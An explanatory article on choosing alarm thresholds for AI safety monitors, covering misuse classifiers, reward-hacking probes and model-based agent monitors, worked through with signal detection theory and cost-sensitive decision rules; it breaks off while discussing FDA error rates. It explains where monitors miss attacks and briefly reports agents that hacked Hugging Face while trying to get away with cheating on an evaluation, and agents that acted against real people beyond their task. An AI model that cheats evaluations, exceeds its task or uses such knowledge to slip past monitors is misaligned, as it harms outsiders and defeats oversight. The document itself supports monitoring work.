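# Setting the alarm threshold of AI safety monitors when the parties weigh misses and false alarms differently

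## Two kinds of error and who pays for them

An AI safety monitor scores the behaviour of an AI model or its users and raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. The alarm may block a request, stop an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser), or send the case to a human reviewer. Every monitor makes two kinds of error. It flags some harmless cases (false alarms) and lets some harmful ones through (misses). Lowering the threshold of a given monitor reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

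Developers use monitors because they cannot guarantee that their models will behave as intended. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review.

A misuse classifier checks users' requests and the model's answers. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic described them as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This fallback is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer.

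A deception detector is a small classifier, called a probe, that looks for a pattern in a language model's activations. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model produces as it works. To build a deception probe, researchers collect activations from honest and dishonest answers and train the probe to tell them apart. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies the method to the related problem of reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task by cheating. The company found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect that signal in real time.

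The monitor can also be another language model that reads an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says this is now common. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes such a service for the company's customers. The service checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when the stakes are high, such as when it transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and can stop the conversation. OpenAI also monitors its own coding agents. In the version that IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) covers, the review began after a session ended, and suspicious cases went to people.

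An anomaly detector scores how far a new case departs from records of ordinary behaviour, so its builders don't need to describe harm. A high score might go to an account that suddenly sends a thousand times its usual traffic, or to an agent that opens files no earlier agent needed for the same job. Security teams have long monitored computer networks this way. The detector raises false alarms when someone does new but legitimate work, and it misses attackers who keep to ordinary-looking steps.

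Developers combine these methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence of layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Such a system can have a threshold at every step.

### The four outcomes

Whatever the kind of monitor, each case ends in one of four ways.

| | The monitor raises an alarm | The monitor stays silent |
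|---|---|---|
| The case is harmful | Hit | Miss (false negative, type II error) |
| The case is harmless | False alarm (false positive, type I error) | Correct rejection |

Four quantities follow from the table:

- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags.
- The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it does not flag. The rest of the harmful cases make up the detection rate.
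- The base rate is the share of all cases that are really harmful.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real.

A monitor with a low false alarm rate can still have low precision if the base rate of harmful requests is low. Suppose a monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, and screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90 of the harmful requests but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If 10,000 requests were harmful, the same monitor at the same threshold would produce 9,000 real alarms and 9,900 false ones, a precision of nearly 48%. Serious misuse is presumably rare among ordinary users, so the people who read a monitor's alarms should expect precision closer to that of the first case.

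Published figures often measure something other than these error rates. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct alarms as well as false ones. If almost all sessions are harmless, the false alarm rate per session cannot be much above 5% either, but neither precision nor the miss rate can be calculated from the figure.

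Even a correct alarm has limits. OpenAI's monitor for customers works asynchronously, alongside the agent rather than ahead of it, so an action may be complete before the alarm comes, and OpenAI warns that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. The company also describes a flag as a sign that the agent's actions need review, not as proof that the agent disobeyed or the user broke a rule.

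### A better detector or a different threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, separates two things that people often confuse: how well a detector distinguishes harmful cases from harmless ones, and where someone has set its threshold.

Suppose that a detector gives harmless cases a score of 0 on average, and that the scores spread around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful cases have the same spread around a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). Here are a weaker detector with a d′ of 2 and a stronger one with a d′ of 3, at three thresholds:

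| Threshold | False alarm rate, either detector | Miss rate, weaker detector | Miss rate, stronger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% |

Each row down the table has a higher threshold, which always means fewer false alarms and more misses. Switching from the weaker detector to the stronger one reduces misses without increasing false alarms.

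A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the same thing graphically, by plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along its curve, whereas a better detector has a higher curve. The plot does not include the base rate, so the same point on a ROC curve can correspond to a precision of either 48% or less than 1%, as it did for the monitor with the million requests.

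The distinction between moving the boundary and improving discrimination matters when a company announces an improvement, because one update can do both. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. At launch the company had deliberately included a wide safety margin, so the classifier blocked many requests that were very probably harmless. The update let many of them through. Anthropic also rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to block, and found the retrained classifier better at picking up subtle differences between benign and dual-use queries (dual-use knowledge serves both medicine and weapons, for instance).

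An 85% fall cannot show how much each change contributed. In the table above, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts false alarms by 86%. This raises the miss rate from 16% to 50% if the weaker detector is used throughout, but the miss rate stays at 16% if the stronger detector has replaced it in the meantime. Anthropic did check that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, which is some evidence that the miss rate didn't rise, but the announcement doesn't give the miss rates before and after, which are needed to judge such an update.

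### When a false positive means the opposite

"False positive" can mean opposite errors in monitoring and in safety certification. In monitoring, a positive is a case the monitor flags, so a false positive is a false alarm. An evaluator who asks whether a model is safe to release may instead call a pass a positive. A false positive is then a dangerous model that passed, which in monitoring is a miss. "Type I error" can also switch meaning, because it depends on which hypothesis the tester takes as the null. Doctors use "sensitivity" for the detection rate, while signal detection theorists use it for d′.

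Whoever measures false alarms must also choose what counts as harmless. In the August announcement, Anthropic defines false positives as alarms on content outside the classifier's scope, and it includes professional virology, toxicology and molecular design in that scope. If a vaccine researcher's innocent question about growing a virus goes to the weaker model, the alarm is a correct detection under this definition, although it is a false alarm if judged by the harm the researcher would have done. The announcement is not quite consistent, since it also counts the legitimate biology users blocked at launch among the false positives. Defining the scope broadly can make the false alarm rate look low without helping any of the blocked users.

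### Who bears which error

A false alarm first affects the person whose request the monitor flagged, and an average rate can hide how unevenly false alarms are spread across users. Fewer than one Fable 5 session in twenty triggered a safeguard at launch, but Anthropic had arranged for most requests about biology and chemistry to fall back, so a biologist was blocked nearly all the time and a novelist perhaps never. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but wrote that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the safeguards improved. The broad classifier therefore let everyone else use the model sooner, and let the company start selling it, while biologists bore most of the burden.

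False alarms affect others as well. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. When an alarm stops an agent, its operator loses the work in progress. OpenAI, for example, offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation, and asks customers to compare what the agent did with what they had intended. Human reviewers spend hours on false alarms, and the developer loses some sales if customers who keep triggering the monitor go elsewhere.

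A miss mostly harms people who have no dealings with the monitor. The extreme case is a biological weapon, and Anthropic justified its wide margin by the possibility that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Lesser harms have already reached outsiders. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goodfire says they were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes another incident, in which agents in the institute's own cyber test took sustained action against real people, beyond anything in their task. These incidents give little guidance on where to set a threshold, but they show who can be harmed when nobody stops an agent in time.

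This division is rough, with exceptions in both directions. Misses can also disrupt the operator's work. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and added real-time monitoring before resuming them. False alarms can harm outsiders when they delay a medicine, because the patients who need it may never have used a chatbot. Anthropic gives examples of medical research that involves dangerous material: scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Nobody can name the patients harmed by such a delay, so they are easy to overlook when weighing the two kinds of error.

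Who is harmed by each error also depends on the kind of monitor. A chatbot's misuse classifier affects honest users almost entirely through false alarms, while malicious users gain from its misses. A company whose agent might delete its files or leak its data suffers from both errors, so it has good reason to want a sensible balance between them. It would be reasonable to give that company some control over the threshold of its agent's monitor. Giving users the same control over a bioweapons classifier would defeat its purpose, because malicious users could set the threshold to avoid being flagged.

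False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. A user whose question about a fish goes to a weaker model notices at once and can complain, while a miss stays invisible until somebody traces a harm back to it, which may never happen. A developer who relies on unsolicited feedback will therefore hear a great deal about false alarms and very little about misses. Commercial pressure also favors reducing false alarms, but the fear of one disaster large enough to outweigh years of complaints favors reducing misses.

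Once someone has assigned a weight to each kind of error, a short formula combines the two weights with the base rate to give a threshold. But the developer, the users, the government and the public would each choose different weights, and in 2026 a company and a government openly disputed the blocking in Fable 5. Which error should a monitor lean towards, and who decides?

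## Turning costs into a threshold

A party can calculate its best threshold if it knows how common harm is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a company's monitor screens 1,000,000 chatbot sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Like the stronger detector described earlier, the monitor has a d′ of 3. Its scores form bell curves centered on 0 for harmless sessions and 3 for harmful ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. The company considers one miss as bad as 10,000 false alarms, so its cost ratio is 10,000.

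### Deriving the rule

Consider all the sessions that receive one particular score. The monitor cannot tell them apart, so the company has to treat them alike. If it flags them, it pays for one false alarm for each harmless session in the group. If it lets them through, it pays for one miss for each harmful session. Leaving aside any cost of correct decisions, the company should flag the group when

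harmful sessions in the group × cost of a miss > harmless sessions in the group × cost of a false alarm.

The number of harmful sessions in the group is proportional to the base rate multiplied by the probability that a harmful session gets this score. The number of harmless ones is proportional to (1 − base rate) multiplied by the probability that a harmless session gets it. Putting these into the inequality and rearranging gives

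likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate) ÷ cost ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the score in a harmful session divided by its probability in a harmless one. The example has 99,999 harmless sessions for each harmful one. Dividing 99,999 by the cost ratio of 10,000 gives a threshold of almost exactly 10, so the company should flag any score at least ten times as probable in a harmful session as in a harmless one.

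Deciding score by score also gives the lowest total cost, because the total is the sum of the costs at each score. Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, gives a short proof by Fox, who had published the theory of signal detectability with Peterson and Birdsall in 1954. Fox looks for the set of inputs that maximises the detection rate minus some weight times the false alarm rate. This quantity is a sum over the inputs in the set, so the best set includes every input that adds to it and none that subtract from it. An input adds to it exactly when its likelihood ratio exceeds the weight.

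To use the rule, the company has to convert the likelihood ratio into a score. For two bell curves of equal spread, Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives

threshold = d′/2 + ln(required likelihood ratio)/d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a d′ of 3 and a required ratio of 10, the threshold is 1.5 + 2.30/3, or 2.27. The formula depends on the equal spread. If harmful scores were more spread out than harmless ones, very low scores could also have a high likelihood ratio, and the company should then flag both ends of the scale.

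The base rate and the costs shift the threshold separately, and their effects add. Starting from 1.5, the midpoint between the two curves, the rarity of harm raises the threshold by 3.84 and the high cost of a miss lowers it by 3.07. Landy describes airport baggage screeners as facing the same two pressures. Bombs are very rare, which is a reason to demand strong evidence before opening a suitcase, but missing one could bring down a plane. Landy adds, citing Wolfe and colleagues (2007), that people are bad at choosing a threshold when one kind of case is much rarer than the other. That is a good reason to calculate the threshold rather than set it by feel.

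People at least respond to costs in the right direction. *Applications of Two-Parameter Decision Theories in Psychology* (Galanter, 1978) describes experiments in which listeners reported whether a weak sound was present, under different tables of payments. Some tables rewarded hits heavily and barely fined false alarms, while others fined a false alarm $1 and paid only 10 cents for a hit. Listeners answered "yes" much more often under the first kind, and the results for the same sound lay along a single ROC curve, as one would expect if the payments moved the threshold but did not change sensitivity.

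### The rule as a probability

Many monitors report a probability of harm instead of a raw score. The probability is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency, so that one in a hundred of the sessions rated at 1% really is harmful. For calibrated probabilities, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a threshold that depends on the costs alone. Writing C_FP for the cost of a false alarm and C_FN for the cost of a miss, the company should flag a session when

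probability of harm > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

This is the likelihood-ratio rule with both sides multiplied by base rate ÷ (1 − base rate). By Bayes' rule, the left side becomes the odds that a session with this score is harmful, and the right side becomes 1 ÷ cost ratio. A cost ratio of 10,000 therefore gives threshold odds of 1 to 10,000, which is a probability of 1 in 10,001. The base rate no longer appears in the threshold because it is already part of the probability.

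The company should therefore flag a session even when it has a 99.99% chance of being harmless. Elkan points out that a bank can similarly be right to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate. The 1 in 10,001 chance of harm applies only to a session exactly at the threshold. Most alarms come from sessions with higher scores, and on average about one alarm in 1,500 is real.

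A party with a cost ratio of 1,000,000 would flag any session with a probability of harm above about one in a million. The base rate, one in 100,000, is already above that threshold, so this party would flag an average session even without a monitor. The monitor is useful because it identifies sessions that are safe enough to let through.

Applying this threshold to uncalibrated probabilities can cause serious errors. Elkan suggests that a developer who doesn't yet know the base rate train the classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples and correct its probabilities later. To do so, the developer multiplies the classifier's odds by the real odds of harm and divides by the odds in the training set. If a classifier trained on an even split gives a session a 99% probability of harm, the odds are 99 to 1. At a base rate of one in 100,000, the corrected odds are 99 to 99,999,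 a probability of about 0.1%. If the company in the example forgot the correction and applied its threshold of 1 in 10,001 directly to the classifier's output, it would flag 94% of all sessions.

Elkan's correction is valid only if harmful sessions still look like the harmful training examples and harmless sessions still look like the harmless ones. A new style of attack changes what harmful sessions look like, so adjusting the odds for a new base rate will not correct for it.

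Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the formula to security operations centres, where analysts decide which alerts to escalate. They assume that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a needless investigation, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.0909. In simulations on a benchmark of network traffic, escalating every alert with a calibrated probability above that threshold greatly reduced the cost-weighted loss, compared with escalating only alerts with a raw score of at least 0.7. The size of the improvement isn't very informative, because Chowdhury and Tanvir chose 0.7 themselves to represent overcautious analysts, and no analysts took part. They also added a safety rule to escalate highly uncertain alerts even below the threshold, but they defined high uncertainty as a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. Those alerts are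 already far above the 0.0909 threshold, so the rule never changes a decision.

### The rule as a point on the ROC curve

Van Trees (2001) proves in *Classical Detection and Estimation Theory* that the slope of a ROC curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold that produces that point. The company in the example should therefore look for the point where the slope is 10.

Suppose that, at that point, the company lowers the threshold just enough to flag another 0.1% of the harmless sessions. This adds about 1,000 false alarms a day. Because the slope is 10, it also catches about another 1% of the harmful sessions, or a tenth of a session a day. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, avoiding a tenth of a miss is worth 1,000 false alarms, so the gain equals the loss. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile anywhere to the left of this point, where the curve is steeper,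 but to the right each additional detection brings more false alarms than it is worth. A party that considers a miss as bad as 1,000,000 false alarms would want a slope of 0.1, which is much further right on the curve.

### Two parties with the same monitor

The table compares the best settings for the two cost ratios, first for the example monitor and then for a better one with a d′ of 4.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Cost ratio | Threshold | False alarms a day | Misses a day | Share of alarms that are real |
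|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 2.27 | 11,700 | 2.3 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 232,000 | 0.12 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2.58 | 5,000 | 0.77 | 1 in 540 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 1.42 | 77,000 | 0.05 | 1 in 7,800 |

With the weaker monitor, the second party would accept about 220,000 more false alarms a day than the first to avoid about two misses. Neither has made a mistake, and they may agree about every fact. The distance between their thresholds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their cost ratios, divided by d′, which here is ln(100)/3, or about 1.5. The base rate doesn't affect this distance, so better data on how many sessions are harmful would move both thresholds without bringing them closer together.

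A better monitor brings the two parties closer. With a d′ of 4, the gap between them shrinks to about 72,000 false alarms and 0.7 misses a day, and both parties get fewer errors of each kind than before.

It also affects whether each party would accept the other's threshold. All costs here are in units of one false alarm. For the party with a cost ratio of 10,000, having no monitor would cost 100,000 a day, from ten misses. Its own preferred threshold lowers this to about 35,000, but the other party's threshold would raise it to 233,000, so it would be better off switching the weaker monitor off than running it at that threshold. The party with a cost ratio of 1,000,000 would rather flag every session, at a cost of about 1,000,000, than accept the first party's threshold, which would cost it 2,330,000.

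With the better monitor, the parties would still disagree about the threshold, but the first would prefer the second's setting to having no monitor, and the second would prefer the first's setting to flagging everything. The first party would lose about 78,000 at the second's setting, compared with 100,000 without a monitor. The second would lose about 777,000 at the first's setting, which is less than it would lose by flagging everything.

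### What belongs in the two costs

The simple rule assigns no cost to correct decisions. In the general version, Landy defines the cost of a false alarm as how much worse it is than correctly staying silent, and the cost of a miss as how much worse it is than a hit. The cost of a miss should therefore include only the harm that an alarm would have prevented. For example, if an agent has already deleted the files by the time the alarm comes, a hit is hardly better than a miss.

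If alarms in the running example prevent half the harm on average, the cost ratio falls from 10,000 to 5,000 and the threshold rises from 2.27 to 2.50. False alarms drop to about 6,200 a day and misses rise to 3.1. A faster response would justify a lower threshold, even with the same detector and the same harm.

Elkan recommends measuring every outcome against the same baseline, the situation before the decision, because people easily count the same thing twice. If a company counts a subscriber's lost fee as a cost of a false alarm and also as a benefit of correctly staying silent, it doubles the weight of that fee and sets its threshold too high.

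Costs can also differ from one case to the next. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment, it loses the full amount when the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount when it is legitimate. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it is above about 2%. By the same reasoning, a company should set a lower threshold for an agent that can transfer money than for one confined to a test environment.

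Under this rule, the party that sets the threshold does best to flag everything if it bears none of the cost of false alarms, and to flag nothing if it bears none of the cost of misses. It will choose a moderate threshold only if it counts both costs, including those that fall on other people.

### How much a wrong estimate costs

Van Trees concedes that costs and base rates are often "merely educated guesses". He concludes that engineers can build the whole detector first and leave the threshold adjustable, because the likelihood ratio of a score doesn't depend on costs or base rates. Parties that assign different costs to misses and false alarms can therefore share one detector, and a company that revises its estimates can change the threshold without retraining.

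Van Trees plots expected cost against the base rate to show the effect of guessing the base rate wrong. The lowest expected cost achievable with any threshold at each base rate forms a curve. The expected cost of a fixed threshold is a straight line that touches the curve at the base rate the threshold was designed for and lies above it everywhere else. The line and the curve almost coincide near that point, so a small error in the guess raises the expected cost only slightly above the minimum.

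In the running example, there are actually 10 harmful sessions a day. If the company believes there are 20, it sets its threshold too low, and its total cost is 8% higher than at the best threshold. If it believes there are 100, its cost more than doubles, and if it believes there are 1,000, its cost is nearly seven times as high. Underestimates raise the cost less here. An estimate of five adds 6%, and an estimate of one adds about 50%. This is because a threshold set too high can never do much worse than having no monitor, while one set too low can produce hundreds of thousands of false alarms.

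The base rate and the cost ratio enter the rule almost exactly as a product, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect. A company that knows the product to within a factor of two can use the cost-based rule with some confidence. If its estimate could be off by a factor of a hundred, it has reason to consider rules that need fewer inputs.

### Capping one kind of error

In 1933 the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proposed a rule that needs neither costs nor base rates. They compared the two kinds of error to convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. They wrote that which error is worse depends on things like the severity of the punishment and the danger from released criminals. Mathematics could be used to control the two risks, but the investigator had to decide how to balance them.

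Their procedure sets the highest acceptable rate for one error and then minimizes the rate of the other. For a monitor, this could mean choosing the test with the fewest misses among those that flag at most 1% of harmless sessions. They proved in the same paper that this test is the one that flags the sessions with the highest likelihood ratios, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

The proof compares two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless sessions. The first flags every session with a likelihood ratio above some value k, and the second uses any other method. The sessions that only the first monitor flags contain the same share of the harmless traffic as those that only the second flags. But every session in the first group has a likelihood ratio above k, and every session in the second has a ratio of k or less, so the first monitor must flag more of the harmful sessions.

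The choice of test can matter a good deal even with the same cap on false alarms. In one of their examples, Neyman and Pearson tried to detect a doubling in the spread of five measurements whose true average was known, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The likelihood-ratio test missed the change 42% of the time, while a test based on the ordinary sample variance, which ignores the known average, missed it 49% of the time.

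The lemma identifies the best test against a single specified alternative, but Neyman and Pearson showed that with several alternatives there may be no test that is best against all of them. A company that wants to catch both bioweapons requests and stolen credentials may have to run two monitors or accept one that is not the best at catching either.

A cap on the false alarm rate is attractive mainly because a company can set it from ordinary traffic. When harm is rare, the share of all sessions flagged is almost exactly the false alarm rate, so the company doesn't need to know how many harmful sessions it missed. A cap also makes sense if the company has a fixed number of reviewers, who can read only so many alarms.

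Some monitors give only coarse scores, such as a rating from 1 to 10, so there may be no threshold that produces exactly the false alarm rate the company wants. Van Trees's solution is to choose between two thresholds at random. Suppose a threshold of 8 flags 0.6% of harmless sessions and a threshold of 7 flags 1.8%. To reach 1%, the company can flag every session rated 8 or above and a random third of those rated 7.

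In the running example, capping the false-alarm rate at 1% gives a threshold of 2.33, with about 10,000 false alarms and 2.5 misses a day. This is close to the best setting for a cost ratio of 10,000. The likelihood ratio at 2.33 implies that the cap is optimal for a party with a cost ratio of about 8,400. Anyone who chooses a cap is therefore also choosing a cost ratio, perhaps without knowing it.

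The implied cost ratio changes with the base rate. Suppose a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) spreads online, and harmful sessions rise from 10 to 1,000 a day. If the scores of harmful sessions still follow the same curve, the capped monitor still raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, but it now misses 250 harmful sessions. The company is acting as if a miss were only 84 times as bad as a false alarm. With its real cost ratio of 10,000, it should lower the threshold to 0.73 and accept 232,000 false alarms to reduce the misses to about 12. Its total cost under the cap is seven times as high as it would be at the lower threshold.

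A cap also causes trouble when harmful sessions become rarer. If there is only one every ten days, the capped monitor still produces 10,000 false alarms a day. At a cost ratio of 10,000, this is about ten times worse than having no monitor. A company that uses a cap should therefore review the cap whenever it has reason to think the base rate has changed. This undermines one of the reasons for choosing a cap, which was to avoid needing the base rate.

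The threshold also depends on which error the company caps. If it limits misses to 1% instead of false alarms, the threshold falls to 0.67 and the monitor flags 250,000 harmless sessions a day, 25 times as many as under a 1% limit on false alarms.

### Preparing for the worst base rate

The minimax rule is for a party that knows its costs but not the base rate. Van Trees imagines that someone picks the base rate to make the monitor perform as badly as possible, and looks for the threshold that keeps this worst result as good as it can be. If correct decisions cost nothing, the answer is the threshold at which

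cost of a miss × miss rate = cost of a false alarm × false alarm rate.

At this setting the expected cost per session is the same whatever the base rate of harmful sessions, so nobody can raise it by changing that rate. This makes the setting attractive when the monitor faces attackers, who decide how often to attack.

The guarantee can greatly increase the total cost. At a cost ratio of 10,000, the minimax threshold in the running example is −0.78, which is below the average score of a harmless session. With 10 harmful sessions a day, the monitor would raise about 782,000 false alarms a day and miss one harmful session every three and a half years. The total cost would be 22 times that of the best threshold and nearly eight times that of having no monitor. The minimax threshold is so low because it is the best threshold for a base rate of 8.5%, or 85,000 harmful sessions a day, the rate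 at which the lowest achievable cost is highest.

Nobody who runs such a service would believe that figure, and a company that can rule it out should do so. It might be confident, for instance, that there are never more than 1,000 harmful sessions a day. The worst case is then 1,000 sessions, so the minimax threshold is the best threshold for that number, which is 0.73. This protects the company during a surge, but on ordinary days it produces 232,000 false alarms, compared with 11,700 at a threshold of 2.27. Whether that is sensible depends on how likely a surge is and how quickly the company could lower the threshold once one began. If it could detect a surge within hours, it would probably do better to run the monitor at 2.27 and keep the lower setting ready.

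## Finding out how each party weighs the errors

The threshold rule requires a cost ratio, and the examples so far have used assumed values. To find a party's real ratio, someone can ask the party directly or work backwards from a setting it already uses.

### Asking with paired choices

Few people can say how many times worse a missed attack is than a blocked researcher, but most can choose between two settings. The two settings compared earlier for the running example differ by about 220,000 false alarms and 2.2 misses a day, so the lower threshold raises about 100,000 extra false alarms for each miss it avoids. A party's cost ratio is above 100,000 if it prefers the lower threshold and below that if it prefers the higher one.

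*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) turns such choices into a binary search, in which each answer narrows the remaining range. The paper proves that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision wanted, and that the method tolerates some inconsistent answers. Suppose a party's ratio lies somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000. The first question is whether it would accept 10,000 more blocked sessions to stop one more attack. If it would, the next question is about 100,000, and if not, about 1,000. Four answers narrow the range to a factor of 1.8, which is precise enough because an error of a factor of two raised the total cost in the running example by less than a tenth.

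One can also ask each party how probable harm must be before it would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. This method works for moderate ratios. But a party that considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm would have to say that it wants a session blocked at a probability of 1 in 10,000 but not at 1 in 20,000, and few people have an intuition for probabilities that small.

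In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between two versions of a bowel scan. The standard scan found 85% of cancers. The "enhanced" scan found 95%, or one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened, but it raised more false alarms, each of which meant an unnecessary colonoscopy. They offered the enhanced scan with more and more false alarms to find the point at which each participant would go back to the standard one. The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false alarms for one more cancer found. The median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number on offer.

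Thirty-eight percent of the patients and 6% of the professionals chose the enhanced scan at every false alarm rate. More would have done so, but the researchers showed everyone who accepted the highest rate extra slides about the harms, and about a third of those people then changed their minds. All the patients had heard that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies cause eight or nine perforations. Some patients may think one more detected cancer is worth that, but the effect of the slides suggests that others hadn't thought it through. A developer who asks people about misuse should say in the question itself what happens to blocked users.

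The answers may also depend on whether people look at percentages or counts. For polyps, which are far more common than cancers, the median patient accepted only 22 extra false alarms per polyp found. The two answers are much closer in percentages, with patients letting the false alarm rate rise by 85 points for cancer and 55 points for polyps. If they were reacting mainly to the percentages, the figure of 4,250 largely reflects how rare cancer is. An interviewer can check for this by repeating a question with a different base rate. Someone who weighs the two errors consistently should still accept the same number of false alarms per miss avoided.

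A median can hide wide disagreement within a group. The review *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* describes a US survey from 2000 in which 80% of 479 respondents would accept 100 false positives per life saved, 63% would accept 500, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. If a chatbot's users differ this much, no single ratio can represent how they all weigh misses against false alarms.

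Paired choices can also show how much a party cares about who gets the false alarms. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact (2023)* proposes questions for policy-makers about systems that predict reoffending. Suppose one system wrongly flags 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and another wrongly flags both groups at the same rate. The policy-maker is asked how high that common rate would have to be before they preferred the uneven system. Someone who answers 25% would accept a rate five percentage points above the uneven system's average of 20% to spread the errors equally. With a misuse classifier, the two groups might be biologists and everyone else.

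### Inferring the ratio from a setting

If a party has chosen its threshold well, its cost ratio follows from the threshold rule:

cost ratio = (1 − base rate) ÷ (base rate × likelihood ratio at the threshold).

The implied cost ratio equals the number of harmless sessions for each harmful one among sessions that score exactly at the threshold. In the running example, the 1% cap on false alarms puts the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 11.9, which implies a cost ratio of about 8,400. If only one session in a million were harmful, the same cap would imply a ratio of about 84,000. The implied ratio also depends on the detector. With a d′ of 4 instead of 3 and the original base rate, the cap implies a ratio of about 27,000.

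The average number of false alarms per real alarm, which anyone can count from a log of reviewed alarms, understates the implied ratio because it includes clear-cut cases with high scores. At the 1% setting, there are 10,000 false alarms a day and 7.5 real ones, so the average is about 1,300 to one, a sixth of the implied ratio.

A developer who chooses a performance measure may also be choosing how to weigh misses against false alarms without knowing it. One common measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate. With calibrated probabilities, the threshold that gives the highest F1 score is half that score. If the best score is 0.8, the monitor flags anything with a probability above 40%, as if a miss were only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. For this reason, *ScopeJudge (2026)*, a study of monitors for AI agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, does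 not rely on F1 alone. A miss there means the agent attacks something outside its agreed scope, while a false alarm sends a legitimate action to a human for approval. The study recommends two settings, one that catches most violations cheaply and one that catches as many as possible before precision collapses.

A party's choice between two whole systems only puts a limit on how it weighs the two errors. *Does AI help humans make better decisions? (2024)* compares judges with an algorithm that assesses defendants before trial. When the outcome is whether a defendant fails to appear in court, judges alone are preferable if a false positive is at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. A court that keeps its judges for this reason could weigh a false negative at any fraction of a false positive up to about 0.61.

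All these inferences assume that someone chose the setting by weighing misses against false alarms. They may have picked a false alarm rate of 1%, for example, just because it is a round number.

### What drug regulators' thresholds imply

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same choice with new drugs. As in safety certification, a "positive" here is a pass, so approving an ineffective drug corresponds to a miss by a monitor, and rejecting an effective drug to a false alarm. The usual standard allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing, which corresponds to a cap on the miss rate. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, calls the conventional error rates arbitrary because they ignore the consequences of each error. He writes that avoiding the rejection of a good drug may matter more for a disease that always kills, while many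 other drugs are available for high blood pressure.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the best cap for 25 leading causes of death. They measured the harm of rejecting an effective drug by the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1, using US data on deaths and disability. They set the harm of approving an ineffective drug at 0.07, the figure for the side effects of medical treatment in the same data. Assuming that half of the drugs in trials work, they chose the cap and trial size together to minimize the expected harm. In the table, the cost ratio is 0.07 divided by the severity.

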